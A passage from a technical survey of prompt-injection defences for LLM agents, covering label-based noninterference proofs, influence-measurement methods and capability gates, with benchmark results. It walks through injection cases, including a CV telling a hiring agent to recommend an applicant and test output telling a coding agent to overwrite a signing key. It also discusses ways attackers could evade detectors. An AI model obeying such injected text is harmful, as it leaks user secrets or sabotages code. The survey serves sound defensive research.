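The proof requires a suitable ω for any two starting points that look alike. Smith and Alpízar found one for simpler programs by deleting the secret parts of the program text. That is impossible here because the model may write some of the code during the run, and many labels don't exist until then.

Garby and colleagues instead define an alternative way of running programs, which skips a computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see and puts an empty placeholder in its place. They then prove three facts about the skipping version:

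- It produces each visible result with at least the probability of the real program, since skipping a computation removes any chance of getting stuck in it.
- It gives the same distribution for any two starting points that look the same to the observer, because it never runs the parts that differ.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping version's distribution can therefore serve as ω for both starting points. Although the idea is simple, the skipping version needs 76 rules. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument.

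The LLMbda interpreter is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the code that runs the agent. Internally it is a deterministic function that takes an extra input called an oracle, a table with an answer for every conversation the model might receive at each step. Garby and colleagues prove that filling in this table at random and then running the interpreter gives exactly the distribution in the noninterference theorem. For a program that requests two tosses from the model of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, both distributions assign probability 0.49 to no heads, 0.42 to one and 0.09 to two.

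In live use, a real model supplies the answers over a network, and the proof does not cover the code that requests them. The proof also assumes that each answer is drawn independently from a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation. This assumption would fail if a provider's model carried information from one conversation to another.

### Endorsement and secrets

Endorsement is a deliberate exception to noninterference for integrity. A badly designed endorsement rule could also compromise confidentiality by removing the "secret" label along with the "untrusted" one.

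Garby and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem. It shows that termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference still holds, however freely programs use `endorse`, for every observer whose view is limited only by confidentiality labels. Even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted text and the program endorses all of it, this cannot leak secrets except through the halting channel.

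The theorem holds for any split of labels into two independent parts. If the parts are swapped, it covers declassification and guarantees that declassifying a secret cannot make untrusted data trusted. But if a designer put every label in the part that endorsement may change, the theorem would still hold without protecting any of them.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Even a well-stated form of noninterference rejects some useful agents, such as a calendar assistant that deliberately reveals the user's availability when it answers meeting requests from strangers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if injecting instructions never lets an attacker tell apart two secrets that the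 reference agent would keep indistinguishable.

If an email tells the agent to send the user's calendar and the agent obeys, the agent still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email also extracts a password-reset code, the agent doesn't count as secure, because no meeting request would have revealed the code. The plan replaces a written policy on what the agent may release.

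Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof covers every way the model might obey instructions, provided that each injection causes a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also covers a random model whose choices meet the same condition, because each outcome of the randomness is then one of the behaviours covered. It does not cover the toy planner, because the secret bit affects that planner's decision to send.

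Relative security does not cover injections that make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) extends the comparison with a reference agent to integrity, and also covers agents with a quarantined model whose answers the attacker chooses.

### Timing, outside data and careless plans

An example from Dongol shows that an agent's security can depend on what the attacker observes. Alice must approve the exact text of each reply before her agent may send it, and each approval covers one message. An injection makes the agent try to send her private data just before the planned reply. The monitor normally refuses this call, but if the private data happens to match the approved reply, the monitor allows it, which uses up the approval, and then refuses the planned one. The attacker receives the same single message in either case, but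 one step earlier when the two match. The agent is therefore relatively secure against an attacker who only reads messages, but insecure against one who also times them. LLMbda's theorems do not cover timing, since they compare only final results.

The proofs also simplify the outside world. Garby and colleagues model tools and data sources as part of the program, which they list as a limitation. A real search engine can log a query and choose its reply based on it. For a similar reason, Dongol excludes tools whose replies depend on the call, because an attacker may run the search engine and the query may already contain the user's data. Both sets of theorems therefore leave out an ordinary way for agents to use the web.

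LLMbda guarantees that a plan without endorsements can do nothing that the tools' label checks forbid, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the plan, provided that the developer labelled the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. A plan with endorsements can get around the integrity checks, and the language does not stop a planner from endorsing everything it reads. An attacker who cannot influence the plan can still exploit its endorsements. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' own agent worked by replacing the contents of a file that the plan had endorsed.

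## Measuring influence inside the model

LLMbda labels each output as if everything the model has read could have influenced it, so its theorems hold whatever the model outputs. This also causes label creep, in which an output takes on the label of a text that had no effect on it.

Several research groups have tried to identify which inputs influenced a model's output and keep only those inputs' labels. Whether this still provides a guarantee depends on what the program does with the other inputs. It can delete them and have the model answer without them, or it can keep the model's original output and drop their labels.

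### Answering from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, delete the other inputs. Their method works like this:

1. The program runs the model on all the documents and records the answer.
2. It picks a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that this label does not allow.
3. It calculates how probable the recorded answer would be given only the remaining documents. The label is acceptable if the score falls by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.
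4. It runs the model again on the remaining documents and returns the new answer with the new label.

In the last step, the model writes the new answer without any untrusted document in its input. A poor choice of λ therefore makes the answer worse, but the label "trusted" is still correct.

Searching over labels also takes much less computation than searching over documents. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, but two labels leave only one alternative to try. The search is guaranteed to find every minimal label only if adding documents never makes the recorded answer less probable. That is not always true of language models, so the search is a heuristic. It found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets. On agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases.

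Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that this search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of label, and that it labels single answers, not tool calls. In their own system, a screener reads the conversation before the model answers and estimates which parts the next step needs. The program joins the labels of those parts, blanks out everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one, and lets the model continue. If the resulting tool call breaks the policy, the program asks the user.

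Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the conversation with numbered markers around each part and lists the relevant parts. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A small open model, OPT-125m, computes attention scores for text that GPT-4o or Claude produced, and a small neural network uses the scores to classify each part as relevant or not. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

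That would be a poor error rate for a security check, but here a mistake mostly makes the system less useful. The model has to work without an untrusted web page if the screener wrongly leaves it out, and the user gets an unnecessary prompt if the screener wrongly includes it. On AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack that broke the policy and lost less than 2% of utility.

The screener reads the attacker's text, so an attacker may still be able to affect which label it picks, and therefore whether the model acts with or without that text. With four possible labels, the choice of label carries at most 2 bits per step.

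### Geometric Information Flow, step by step

Deleting text and answering again shows what the model does without an input, but it does not measure how strongly that input affected an output the model has already produced. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, called Geometric Information Flow. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers that a program can change by tiny amounts. The method adds a little random noise to the embeddings of one span of text and estimates how much the next token would reveal about that noise.

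1. **Perturb the span.** If the span has k tokens, its embeddings contain k × d numbers. Let U be a list of k × d random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ. Add U to the span's embeddings and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
2. **Follow the change into the model.** Just before choosing a token, the model has a hidden state, a list of m numbers. For small noise, the hidden state moves by about JU. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each hidden number changes with each embedding number.
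3. **Follow it to the output.** A matrix W turns the hidden state into V scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the scores move by about WJU. The model converts the scores into p, the list of probabilities for the next token.
4. **Measure the shift.** The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily an observer could tell two distributions apart. For a small change z in the scores, it is about ½ zᵀFz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, and diag(p) is a table with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
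5. **Substitute a simpler channel.** Let A = F^½WJ, where F^½ is the matrix square root of F. Imagine an observer who receives AU + N, where N is a list of V independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In this Gaussian channel, each perturbation is exactly as easy to detect as the approximation in step 4 implies.
6. **Compute the information.** The mutual information between U and what this observer receives is

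½ log det(I + τAAᵀ),

where I is the V × V identity matrix and det is the determinant. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

The determinant adds up contributions from separate directions of change. If A stretches the noise by a factor s in some direction, that direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + τs²) bits. A direction with τs² = 3 contributes 1 bit, and one that leaves the output unchanged contributes nothing.

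Štorek and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hiring agent. Its system prompt requires five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. An applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript and some Python, along with an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys, and the measured flow into its recommendation is 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 from the system prompt and 16 from the remaining text, so the applicant's instruction had more influence than the employer's criteria.

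These bits describe how visible slight noise would be, and they grow with τ, which the researchers choose. They are not comparable with the log₂(n) limit on a typed answer, where n is the number of options the attacker has.

### What the proof covers

The quantity of real interest is I(U; Y), the mutual information between the noise and the model's actual next token, Y. Calculating it would require averaging the model's output over every possible perturbation, which is why the method substitutes a Gaussian channel. The main theorem relates the two:

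I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. To prove the theorem, Štorek and colleagues first compare each perturbed distribution with the original p instead of the average over all perturbations, which can only raise the estimate. They then show that the average divergence is (τ/2) tr(AAᵀ) + o(τ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Finally, they show that the trace term differs from the determinant formula by at most order τ².

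Lean checked this argument for one fixed prompt, one span and one output position. The theorem assumes that near the original embeddings, the error of the straight-line approximation in step 2 is at most a constant times the squared size of the perturbation. Lean did not check whether any particular model satisfies this assumption, or what the constant is. The proof also does not verify the deployed software, which estimates tr(AAᵀ) with a randomised method called Hutch++. The proof assumes this method's accuracy.

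However, an attacker writes whole sentences, and replacing a single word moves an embedding a long way. The theorem doesn't quantify the o(τ) term, so it gives no bound for noise of any specific size, let alone for a new paragraph.

*Sightline* includes a Lean-checked proof that this gap matters, because an attacker's text can completely decide the output while the measured influence is close to zero. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with scores 20u and 0, where u depends on the attacker's text. At u = 1 the model almost always picks the first token, and Geometric Information Flow measures a sensitivity of less than one millionth. At u = −1 the model picks the other token.

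The cause is the matrix F, which gives a change in token scores less weight when the model is more certain. With two tokens of probability p and 1 − p, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. An injection that leaves the model certain what to do next can therefore get a very low influence score. Such certainty is common. In about one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave less than 1% of the probability to all tokens except the most likely one.

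Štorek and colleagues' example of certified zero flow has the same problem. An agent turns private notes into a public Reddit comment that leaves out the user's home address, and the address gets a score of zero. The address may have had no effect on the comment, but a local score of zero cannot certify that.

### Detection, small models and cost

The method works better as a detector than its proof would lead one to expect. Štorek and colleagues describe its recall as near-perfect. In their main test, they counted how many of the highest-scoring input tokens for each tool call belonged to the known injection. They then calculated the probability that a run that violated a policy outranks one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. On AgentDojo, averaged over six open models, this probability was 0.75 with the top five tokens and 0.91 with the top 50. Their version of the attention method from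 *RTBAS* scored 0.56 and 0.84.

A real monitor is not told which tokens are the injection, so in a more realistic test the program passed the one to three most influential spans to a language-model judge, which allowed or denied the call. Every judge scored between 0.97 and 1.22 times as high as when it read the whole run. Qwen3-8B matched GPT-5.5 on two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eighty-first of the cost. But because the judge is a language model, an attacker can try to manipulate it as well.

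Computing exact scores would take thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token, one for every number in the hidden state. Hutch++ estimates the scores with a few random probes instead. Even with a single probe, its token rankings had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the exact rankings. The scores themselves were much less accurate, with a relative error of 36% even at the highest setting tested. Finding influential text therefore takes little computation, but a policy that blocked every flow above, say, 20 bits would rely on rough estimates.

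The method also needs access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models do not provide. Štorek and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B analyse runs by Qwen3-32B and by GPT-OSS-120B, which is from a different family and 200 times the small model's size. Using the small model changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.7 percentage points. The theorem then applies only to the small model's computation, and the evidence that the analysis carries over to the large model is experimental. Attackers can also use the small model, by running it themselves and rewording an injection until the method gives it a lower score.

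### Sightline's calibrated threshold

*Sightline* measures attention from the output to each input, a quantity that does not shrink when the model is confident. Its theory is based on the fact that information in a transformer moves between token positions only through attention. If no later position attends to a piece of text, small changes to that text cannot affect the output.

Attention does not reliably show which text influences a model's output. A model can attend to text without using it, and in some models, changing text that gets almost no attention can flip the output. *Sightline* therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate real use.

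After a model call, the program runs the model once more over the recorded input and output. Each of a transformer's attention heads assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. For every head and every input, the program records the average and peak attention from the output to that input, and the input's share of the attention paid to the whole prompt. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression combines them into one score, and the program drops the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

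The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling error rates. Suppose the developer has 999 groups of model calls and draws from each group one input known to have reached the output. To miss at most 1% of such inputs, the program sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 999 scores. If a new group comes from the same source as the others, the score of the input drawn from it is equally likely to land at any rank among the 1,000, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most 10/1,000.

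"Known" here means that at least two of three language models, after comparing their reasons, agreed that the output visibly used the input. The error rate is measured against those judgements.

*Sightline* removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, in a test on calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects. Each method's threshold was set for 1% misses. The best competing method on each model removed 22% to 38%. Geometric Information Flow removed at most about 12%, because its low scores on confident outputs require a lower threshold. Štorek and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with their method beating attention. The tasks differed, and each team wrote its own versions of the competing methods, so the comparison is not settled.

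The agent test was smaller, using 120 recorded steps of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, with the threshold set for 5% misses. *Sightline* removed 50.0% of the label creep at a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. A FIDES-like policy, applied to the remaining labels, still blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. Because the steps were recorded, the test did not measure how many more tasks an agent would complete with half its label creep gone.

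The extra pass took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and Geometric Information Flow took 7 to 14 times as long.

### Reconstructing influence after a run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks an agent's logs for influence after a run ends. It can follow text through paraphrases and through memory that the agent reuses days later, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

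NeuroTaint builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did. For each sensitive tool call, it searches the arguments for traces of earlier untrusted text, starting with the test that takes the least compute. It first looks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for overlapping wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similarity to individual passages of a long document. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. This last test is for cases where a web page changes which tool the agent uses but none of the page's text appears in the call. The model's stated confidence is not a calibrated probability.

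Cai and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 400 scenarios. In 200 of them, untrusted text is meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 score of 0.928. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per run.

The paper's version of FIDES had an F1 score of only 0.522, but this is weak evidence about how well conservative labels work. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667. A tracker that joins every label should miss almost nothing within a single session, but this version missed 92 of the 200 positive scenarios and raised no alarms on 4 of the 20 agent frameworks.

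NeuroTaint's threat model also excludes attackers who disguise text, for example with lookalike characters. The content tests depend on the wording or meaning remaining recognisable.

### An error rate and a rule for every input

*Sightline* offers the strongest statistical guarantee of these methods, but the guarantee holds only on average, and misses can cluster where they do the most harm. In one analysis with the threshold set for a 5% miss rate overall, *Sightline* missed 10.1% of the flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth corrects this but removes fewer labels. Misses also accumulate over a run. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a miss, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 18% chance of losing at least one label that matters.

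The larger problem is that the theorem assumes new calls come from the same source as the calibration calls, while attackers deliberately choose unusual text. An attacker who finds wording that the model follows but the regression scores as unused can send it to every user of the agent. The miss rate for those calls could approach 100% without contradicting the theorem. The experiments used AgentDojo's injections, which nobody had written to evade *Sightline*.

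A conservative label does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the text's content. Noninterference proofs require labels with this property because they cover every input an attacker could supply. Once a program drops a label based on an estimate, the proof no longer applies to that value. Dropping the label this way is an automatic endorsement or declassification with a measured error rate.

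For an agent whose worst mistake is a misfiled note, a 1% error rate may be acceptable if it halves label creep. If a single missed label could lead to a payment, a developer can use the same estimate more safely to choose which text to delete, then rerun the model without it, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. A wrong estimate would then mean an extra model call and perhaps a worse answer, but the new answer's label would still be correct. The *Sightline* experiments did not include this combination.

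## Capabilities held outside the model

Label tracking has to establish what influenced a call before a policy can be applied to it. A capability check needs less information because it only determines whether the agent holds a permission that covers the call.

### The confused deputy

Most programs run with ambient authority, meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it. A program that Alice starts can open any file she can, just by giving its name.

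*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a security failure at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

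The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler held authority from both the company and the user, but could not specify which to use when it opened a file. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is a capability that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply a capability, rather than a name, for the debugging output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

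An introduction to capabilities on the weblog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In their design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation, and the program refers to them by their position in it. The program cannot forge a capability because it cannot write to the list.

Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis develops the same idea for programming languages. An object capability is a reference to an object, and code can act on an object only if it has such a reference. The holder can delegate by passing the reference on. The holder can also delegate a narrower permission, for example by wrapping a file in an object that allows only reading and passing on the wrapper. To be able to revoke access later, the holder passes on a forwarding object that it can switch off.

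### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler had no way to specify which permission it was using for each operation. Letting a hijacked planner choose a capability for each step would not solve its problem, because the attacker controls the choice. Designers therefore keep the permissions outside the model, in a reference monitor, or gate, that checks each proposed call against the permissions the agent holds. This limits what a hijacked planner can do, but the planner can still misuse any permission the agent has.

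Popular agent frameworks do not include such a gate by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent sees, but none checks each call's argument values against a policy unless the developer adds that check. A type check on a payment tool would accept the attacker's account number because the number is valid.

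In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default code redirected payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. It also refused 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because checking whether that value exceeds a limit always returns "no". The gate is part of the trusted computing base, so a small bug in it can defeat the protection.

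### CapScope's check

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, a gate for coding agents. A capability in CapScope is a pair, Cap[e, φ]. The first part, e, is an effect type: read, write or execute. The second, φ, is a predicate, which takes a call's arguments and returns true or false. The capability covers a call to tool t with arguments a if

eff(t) = e and φ(a) = true,

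where eff(t) is the type of effect that t has. Each agent has its own store of capabilities, which the model cannot read or change. A call runs only if the store of the agent that made it contains a capability that covers it.

Before the agent opens any file, a language model uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit on permissions. When an agent delegates a subtask, the sub-agent gets only capabilities within that limit. Cap[e, φ′] is within Cap[e, φ] if φ(a) is true whenever φ′(a) is.

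The predicate has to interpret an argument the same way the computer will. The path `src/../.github/deploy.yml` starts with `src/` but leads out of that folder, and a symbolic link inside the folder can point anywhere. CapScope resolves `..` segments and symbolic links before it checks whether the file is in the permitted folder.

Shell commands are harder to restrict. CapScope rejects command substitution, which runs one command inside another. It splits compound commands into parts and checks the start of each part against a list of permitted commands. Permission to run `pytest` therefore covers `pytest tests/` but not `pytest && curl evil.com`. Commands that only read or navigate, such as `grep`, always pass.

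The parser also discards redirections, which send a command's output to a file. Under these rules, `grep key notes.txt > src/auth/keys.py` counts as a harmless `grep`, although it overwrites a source file. Bouras and colleagues leave redirections to a separate sandbox, without which an agent that has no write permission could still use them to change files.

### A harmful edit in a permitted folder

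Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing login tests. The ceiling lets it read the project, write to files under `src/` and run the tests. An attacker plants a message in the test output, telling the agent that a signing key has changed and that it should restore the build by writing a new key to `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

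An agent that can write only under `src/` cannot change the user's SSH settings, but it can still replace the signing key, because the repair needs the same permission. To prevent this, CapScope divides the work between sub-agents. The runner runs the tests and cannot write, while the patcher edits the code.

| Proposed write | One set of permissions for all agents | Separate permissions |
|---|---|---|
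| Runner changes `~/.ssh/config` | Blocks | Blocks |
| Runner replaces the key in `src/auth/keys.py` | Allows | Blocks |
| Patcher replaces the key in `src/auth/keys.py` | Allows | Allows |

The last row still matters if the patcher reads the attacker's message, for instance in a source comment. CapScope can narrow the patcher's permission to the one file that needs repair, which would protect the key. But no predicate on paths can keep a harmful line out of the file that the patcher is supposed to edit.

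Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements on five small Python bugs. They planted each attack in five places, such as a README file or the test output, and ran every combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash. The attacks tried to run a script in the project or write to a project file.

| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
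| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, and the gate blocked most of these attempts. Agents often retried after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Injected text can influence which permissions within the ceiling the orchestrating agent requests for a sub-agent. Nobody tailored the attacks to this route, so a determined attacker might succeed in more than 3 of 75 runs.

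### Leaks made of permitted calls

An agent may have permission to read a customer file and to email a supplier. If a prompt injection makes the agent email that file to the supplier, the agent's permissions allow both the read and the email. Acharya and Gupta (2026) call this capability chaining in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*.

The gate checks the email's recipient but has no record of where the text came from. A label would keep that record even if the model paraphrased the file, so the permitted-readers rule would block the email. Conversely, the trusted-context rule lets an agent delete anything as long as it has read nothing untrusted, but a capability can limit the damage if the model makes a mistake.

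*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a cruder remedy, a policy that forbids an agent from holding two kinds of permission in the same session, such as access to sensitive data and to an external channel. This stops the leak without tracking any data, but it also blocks a harmless email to the supplier, much as label creep does. The ban also has to outlast the read permission, because the secret stays in the conversation after the permission expires.

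AgentCap includes a tool that checks such rules before deployment. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the tool classified all 28 pairs and found that no permitted pair combined sensitive data with an outside channel. It also found that two contradictory rules prevented the agent from ever obtaining its permission to delete a customer.

### Taking permissions back

A permission that an agent needs for one step often lasts for the whole task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws such permissions when the step is finished. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and then must carry it over to `src/serialization.py`.

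1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. The planner requests access to the second file. A contract written for the task lists this as a permitted extension, so PORTICO issues a handle, an opaque reference that works only for this file and this grant.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests itself. When they pass, it cancels the handle.
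5. If the planner tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The planner cannot extend a grant by writing that the subtask is unfinished, because only trusted events count. The handle is closer to Hardy's capability than CapScope's paths are, because it both identifies the file and authorises access to it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after the step had ended, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, a live model was instructed to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the version history or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without revocation and failed with it. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they show that the code works but don't measure how often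 an attacker would benefit from a leftover permission.

Revocation reduced task completion. On coding tasks that often needed extra permissions, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO, compared with 180 (97%) with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. With only its starting permissions, it completed 21%. Someone also has to write a contract for every task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes.

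An agent keeps the information it has read even after its permission to read it is withdrawn. If it read a password through a handle, the password stays in the conversation after PORTICO cancels the handle, and only a label records that later messages might contain the password.

### Passing permissions between agents

AgentCap issues permissions as signed tokens. Each token names an agent, a session, an action and a resource, and has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway checks the signature and the limits before forwarding a call to the tool.

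An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the call budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The new token's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The chain must end because d falls with every step. Delegation here cannot narrow the resource, whereas CapScope can narrow a folder to a single file. The inequality for b limits each recipient separately, so an agent that delegates to three others needs another rule to limit their combined total.

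In controlled tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to broaden a delegated token's permissions or use the token in an unrelated session. Agents can still exchange ordinary messages, which carry no permissions. But a hijacked worker could send a message that persuades its supervisor to use the supervisor's own permissions, making the supervisor a confused deputy.

### Permissions that depend on where an argument came from

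An agent with permission to send money could still send it to the wrong recipient. AgentCap policies can require trusted support for specific arguments, such as the recipient. AgentCap blocks the call if the value appears only in untrusted text, but the payment can go ahead if the user also typed it. This is a limited form of integrity tracking because it covers only the arguments marked in the policy.

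Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on 949 AgentDojo attacks. The attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there were no attacks, the system reduced task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o changed only the agent's words, used arguments the policy had not marked, or came through data fields nobody had labelled.

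*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. The first derives permissions from the user's authenticated request and tests each call's effects against them. The second builds a graph of where values came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. Li and colleagues prove that blocking such a path separates the data from the effect, as far as the graph represents the real flows. They state that this guarantee is weaker than noninterference.

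The tested version does not always keep that guarantee, because it can restore a call that the path check blocked if the permission check accepts it. An experiment on 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B shows the reason for this exception. On the AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. But the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks with the path check alone, compared with 64.6% with the permission check alone and 76.8% with no defence. With the full system, it completed 67.2%. Adding the path check to the permission check therefore brought no measurable security benefit on these cases.

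Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to 30 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) divides authority more finely. Suppose an agent reads the log of a failed software build. The log is a reasonable source for the name of the file that failed, but not for the choice of tool, the claim that someone has approved a change, or the decision to try again. Each call therefore needs authority for its important arguments, for its effect, and for being made at all, and all three must refer to exactly the same action. Trusted code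 can release a value from the log for one named argument, which amounts to endorsing the value for that argument only.

For an edit to source code, a trusted validator authorises the exact change, and the gate refuses any other. This permits much less than write access to a folder. The validator must still recognise harmful changes, which the system does not guarantee.

Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action in 400 coding episodes. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In the other 169 episodes, the model's output was unusable (73), the change received no authorisation (61), or the authorised change did not complete the task (35). In a separate test of 192 cases, one gate checked only the format of each call and let attackers' values through in every case.

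### Who writes the permissions

A gate needs exact rules, but users make requests in ordinary language. AgentCap's developers wrote a policy by hand for each AgentDojo setting. A company can do this for an agent with a few fixed duties, but even experts leave gaps. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields in total, and found 18 faults in the first drafts, nine of them severe.

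In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a developer writes general rules that hold for every task, and a language model writes further rules from the user's request, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent adopts a change automatically if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. Otherwise someone has to approve it. A solver, which is ordinary software for deciding logical formulas, compares the two policies, so a manipulated model cannot pass off an expansion as a restriction.

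The model can still restrict the policy wrongly. If the first policy allows messages to anyone, an injection could lead the model to restrict them to only the attacker, and the solver would accept that. The attacker gains no new permission, but only because the first policy was already too broad.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% with the first policy alone and to 1.0% with updates. In this test, the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% depends partly on the model not proposing harmful expansions and does not measure the protection that the approval step can give. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the updates for relying on prompt engineering and recommends a separate, isolated model to evaluate them.

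Generated rules can also be too narrow. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Progent often failed because its rules allowed only values that the model had predicted. The comparison favours AgentCap because its developers had read the benchmark's task descriptions before writing their policies.

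*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which keeps all untrusted text away from the model that writes the agent's security policy. That model works from the user's request and information the developer has declared trusted, such as email addresses and file names. It gives a reason for each rule so that a person can review it, and ordinary code enforces the policy. In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that banned all changes.

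Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. A policy writer that cannot read those emails cannot predict which actions they will legitimately require.

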